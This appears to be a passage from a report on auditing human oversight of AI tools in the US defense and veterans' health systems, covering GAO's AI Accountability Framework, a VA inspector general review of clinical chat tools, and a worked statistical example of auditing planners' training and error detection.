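None of the American or British reviews measured how well officers judge an AI tool's output, and most had other subjects. But even an auditor who tried to study this would have trouble, because audits work better on some kinds of question than on others.

### Finding a standard to audit against

An audit finding needs a written criterion, and the human-judgment principle is a weak one. Suppose an officer approves an AI-drafted plan after reading it for four minutes. An auditor may think that was too quick, but the principle only calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The officer's commander can reply that four minutes was appropriate for that plan, and may be right. No single review time would suit both an air-defense crew, which has seconds, and a planner, who may have an hour.

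Auditors can also borrow a standard from elsewhere. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* describes a review in which GAO compared the Defense Department's rules for testing weapons with the practices of leading companies, which include collecting user feedback throughout development. The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partially agreed with five and rejected one, which would have had the Navy require test plans to formalize continuing input from end users. The Navy answered that under its policy, programs were already supposed to work with fleet operators. The department accepted most of the recommendations at least in part, even though an agency can more easily refuse a standard it never promised to meet.

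An auditor can also look for an existing rule. In September 2025 GAO counted 94 current AI requirements, in laws, executive orders and guidance, that applied across the government or had government-wide implications. Any of these would make a firmer criterion than a principle. The auditor would first have to check that the requirement covered the Department of Defense and the tool being audited, since the department is exempt from some rules that bind civilian agencies, such as the requirement to list their AI uses.

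### GAO's AI Accountability Framework

GAO made a broader attempt to solve this problem in June 2021, when it published its AI Accountability Framework for agencies and the people who audit them. Taka Ariga, then GAO's chief data scientist, said it "pushes a lot of these aspirations down to the practices, procedures and questions level", according to AFCEA's *Federal AI Framework Aims at Accountability, Responsibility*. GAO drew on a forum of experts, a literature review and interviews to write 31 key practices under four principles:

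| Principle | Key practices | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 9 | Goals, responsibilities, values, workforce, risk, specifications and compliance |
| Data | 8 | Whether the data are reliable, representative and secure |
| Performance | 9 | Whether the parts and the whole system do their job, including checks for bias and procedures for human supervision |
| Monitoring | 5 | Whether the system still works as conditions change, and whether to keep or expand it |

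For each practice, GAO lists questions to ask, documents to collect and people to interview, which gives an auditor a way to begin checking a vague principle. For example, under the practice on values, the auditor asks what policies an organization has written to make its use of AI consistent with its announced principles.

The practice on human supervision is the most relevant to the planning cell. Auditors ask how the organization chose the degree of human involvement, what procedures it set and how far it followed them. GAO suggests closer supervision where an output could have serious consequences. Auditors collect test plans and assessments of how the workload is divided between people and the system, and check whether the system gives people accurate information they can interpret. They also interview "test users", developers, designers and program managers.

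For a planning tool, the test users would be officers who tried it during development. They could tell an auditor whether they understood its warnings and had time to check its drafts. Under GAO's procedure, auditors collect these officers' views on whether the supervision is appropriate, but don't measure how often the officers catch mistakes. Officers who volunteer to try new software may also be more attentive than those who receive it later.

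The workforce practice covers people with skills in designing, developing, deploying, assessing and monitoring AI. One of its questions is how the organization checks that personnel have the skills and training for their assigned responsibilities. An auditor could stretch this question to include a planner, who has to watch for bad drafts. However, GAO suggests interviewing management, program managers and human resource specialists, so an auditor could follow the procedure exactly without interviewing a planner.

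The defense reviews seem to have made little use of the framework, at least to examine users. The DoD IG finished its first audit before the framework existed. GAO used a separate list of ten characteristics in its 2022 review of AI strategies and cited the framework as background in its 2023 workforce review. Press accounts of the October 2026 review describe the Responsible AI tenets and the Pathway but don't mention the framework, though GAO may have used it in ways they didn't report. None of the published findings from these reviews shows that an auditor asked users of a particular planning tool the framework's questions on human supervision.

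### Officials who describe their own projects

The officials in GAO's ten-project survey were describing systems they had helped build, so their unfavorable answers deserve more weight than their favorable ones. Four reported failing to align their project's requirements with the tenets, and they had little to gain by making that up. An official could easily be generous, though, about what counts as an "initial step".

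An official can also give a true answer that listeners read too much into. Harris (2025), in *Veterans Affairs*, told a House subcommittee on GAO's behalf that the Department of Veterans Affairs had reported setting guidelines on the appropriate use of AI and training staff to protect and share federal information properly while using generative AI. A month later, the department's inspector general began a review that found clinicians using AI chat tools without adequate safeguards. Both accounts could be accurate, because a course on keeping patient records private need not teach a nurse to spot a symptom the AI invented.

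In *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the UK Ministry of Defence assesses its own "organisational maturity" in carrying out Responsible AI practices. This can help the ministry find its weak spots, since insiders know where to look, but outsiders can't easily tell how strictly it assessed itself.

Auditors can deal with much of this by checking what officials tell them. If a program manager reports that all planners are trained, the auditor can ask for the roster, pick 20 people from it and call them. It would help if the program manager were not present for the calls.

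### Users an auditor cannot easily see

Many of the most important plans are on classified networks. Auditors with the right clearances can examine the tools there, but the public may see only part of their findings. For example, DoD OIG released a redacted version of its 2024 evaluation of the CDAO's office. If an audit report's entire chapter on planners were secret, outsiders could easily conclude that auditors had not examined the subject.

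Auditors can reduce this problem by publishing combined figures. An adversary would learn very little from a statement that 70 percent of users across ten unnamed tools had completed the required training.

A narrow assignment can also keep users out of an audit. If a committee asks GAO about AI contracts, GAO will report on contracts. But the Comptroller General can start work without a committee's request, and GAO used that authority for its 2025 count of AI requirements. It could use the same authority to examine planners if it thought the subject worth the staff time.

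Auditors who are free to choose their subject may still not get cooperation. In the same 2025 review, officials at the White House budget office declined to meet with GAO, and the White House science office sent only written comments. An auditor who asked a combatant command for the drafts behind a real war plan should expect more resistance than GAO faced when reviewing a list of federal requirements.

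### Courses are easier to count than decisions

Personnel records can show which Marines have finished the Corps' basic AI course, but no database records which officers made good decisions with AI. Those decisions are hard to judge by their results, because headquarters write many plans that nobody carries out, and a bad plan may succeed if the enemy's is worse. Experienced officers also disagree about which of two plans is better.

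Auditors tend to count course completions, which is reasonable as long as they report the result as only that. But a commander under pressure to raise the completion rate can do so by letting people click through the slides without paying attention.

An auditor can measure one small part of judgment by testing whether officers catch a planted error, since the right answer is known in advance. The test leaves out a lot, because an officer who notices a wrong bridge weight may still choose a poor place to cross the river. The auditor doesn't have to run the test personally. It may be enough to ask whether the headquarters ran one, then check how it chose the officers and scored their answers.

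### Clinicians with AI chat tools

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is a civilian department that provides health care to former service members. A VA doctor with a fluent AI-drafted note and another patient waiting is in much the same position as the staff officer. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) looked more closely at what users were doing than the defense reviews did.

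The inspectors studied VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, two general-purpose tools that staff may use with patient information. They read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes, and interviewed leaders. They also examined traces that users had left:

- Two staff members had built an application for sharing prompts, the instructions that users give to a chat tool. Of the 135 prompts in it, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summaries.
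- The busier of two online discussion sites about AI had 10,997 active users in 90 days.
- The patient safety reporting system receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

The search could have come back empty even if AI had contributed to patient harm, because the system had no category for AI and nothing marked which medical records staff had written with it. A safety manager could report a wrong dose without knowing that a chat tool had drafted the note that led to it. The AI lead at the agency's patient safety center told the inspectors that the problem was "very tricky."

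Veterans Affairs offered general training, tip sheets and presentations. But nobody centrally checked the prompts that clinicians shared or what the AI tools produced from them. The department also couldn't measure how widely clinicians used the tools for patient care. The people responsible for AI didn't coordinate with the patient safety center when they introduced the tools.

The inspectors had a stronger criterion than an ethical principle. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires agencies to take minimum precautions with "high-impact" AI, including testing before deployment, monitoring, and adequate human training and assessment. Veterans Affairs had applied these precautions to a product that listens to appointments and drafts notes, but not to the chat tools, although most of the shared clinical prompts served a similar purpose.

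Leaders had compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for how they used them. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes something new. They mainly criticized the leaders for supplying the tools without safeguards, although FedScoop's headline, *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds*, attributes the haste to clinicians.

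Even this review did not measure judgment. VA OIG describes no interviews with ordinary clinicians and no test of whether they notice errors. For error rates, it relied on a published study of AI-written clinical documentation, in which Elham Asgari and colleagues found a hallucination (invented content) rate of 1.5 percent and judged 44 percent of the hallucinations major. These figures describe the software's mistakes before anyone corrects them, and doctors might catch nearly all of them or only a few, depending on how careful or tired they are.

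The inspectors themselves used an AI tool, Copilot Chat, to help review transcripts and documents, and wrote that they had checked its output against the originals. They probably did, but readers have to take their word for it, just as GAO had to take the word of ten project officials.

In January, before the full report came out, the inspectors warned of the danger in a preliminary memorandum, VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Veterans Affairs then gave the patient safety center a place in its AI governance. In June the inspectors recommended that the department define which clinical uses it permits, consider extending the stricter safeguards to chat tools, and train staff to recognize and report safety problems involving AI. The department agreed to the first in principle and to the other two fully, and set a target of April 2027 for all three.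 It promised guidance that would include education for specific uses and penalties for misuse.

One planned change is to add an AI category to the patient safety reporting system that Veterans Affairs shares with the Defense Health Agency, part of the Department of Defense. The category could therefore reveal errors in military hospitals too.

### A worked audit of a planning tool

In a hypothetical example, an auditor visits a headquarters where 1,200 people act on drafts from an AI planning tool. The auditor asks for one document for each of the five steps between a principle and a prepared user.

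| Step | Document requested | What the headquarters provides |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | The policy on human judgment | The department's published principle |
| Assigned task | An order making someone responsible for preparing users, with a date | An order to the chief of staff, due in March |
| Identified user | A list of everyone who acts on the tool's drafts | A list of 1,200 names |
| Training and qualification | The rule on training, and the records | An order that all users finish a two-hour course before first use, with completion records |
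| Testing | Results showing how well planners perform with the tool | A survey of how much planners like it |

The headquarters' documents have been satisfactory until the last step, the check of training records. The auditor picks 100 of the 1,200 names at random and finds that 62 have completed the course.

Another sample would probably give a slightly different number, so the auditor calculates a 95 percent interval. If the auditor repeated the sampling many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true share. A common approximation is:

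0.62 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 100) = 0.62 ± 0.095

That gives about 52 to 72 percent. Across the headquarters, roughly 340 to 580 people are using the tool without training. The finding is strong because the order covers everyone, so even one untrained user would violate it, and the auditor has the names of 38.

The auditor then picks 40 of the 62 trained users at random and gives each a draft with a planted error, such as a route over a bridge too weak for the tanks. Twenty-four of them, or 60 percent, catch the error, with a confidence interval of about 45 to 75 percent.

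This is good evidence that trained users in this headquarters often miss errors of this kind. It doesn't show how they would do with a subtler error, or when nobody is testing them. Whether the result counts as a failure depends on the standard. If the commander had required at least 80 percent of trained users to catch such an error, the headquarters would clearly have fallen short, because the whole interval is below 80 percent. With a standard of 70 percent, the auditor couldn't be sure. This headquarters has no standard, so the auditor can report the number and recommend setting one, but can't report a violation.

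Completion records don't show whether users can catch errors. The auditor would have found the same 62 records if five of the 40 users tested had caught the error, or if 38 had. The test also can't show whether the course helped, because no untrained users took it. If 24 of 40 untrained users had also caught the error, the course would probably be doing little for this skill. If only eight had, it might be doing a lot, although people who finish courses on time may already be more careful. The headquarters could find out whether the course helps by choosing at random who takes it first and testing both groups before the rest take it.

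From these two figures, the share of all users who would catch the error could be anywhere from 37 to 75 percent, even before allowing for sampling error. The low end is the product of the two figures and assumes that every untrained user would miss the error, while the high end assumes that every untrained user would catch it. None of these numbers can replace a decision test.

The auditor should therefore write two findings. The first is that people are using the tool without the training the order requires, which the headquarters can fix by blocking their logins until they finish the course. The second is that trained users miss many planted errors and nobody has set a standard for catching them. If the headquarters raises course completion to 100 percent, the auditor can close the first recommendation but should leave the second open.
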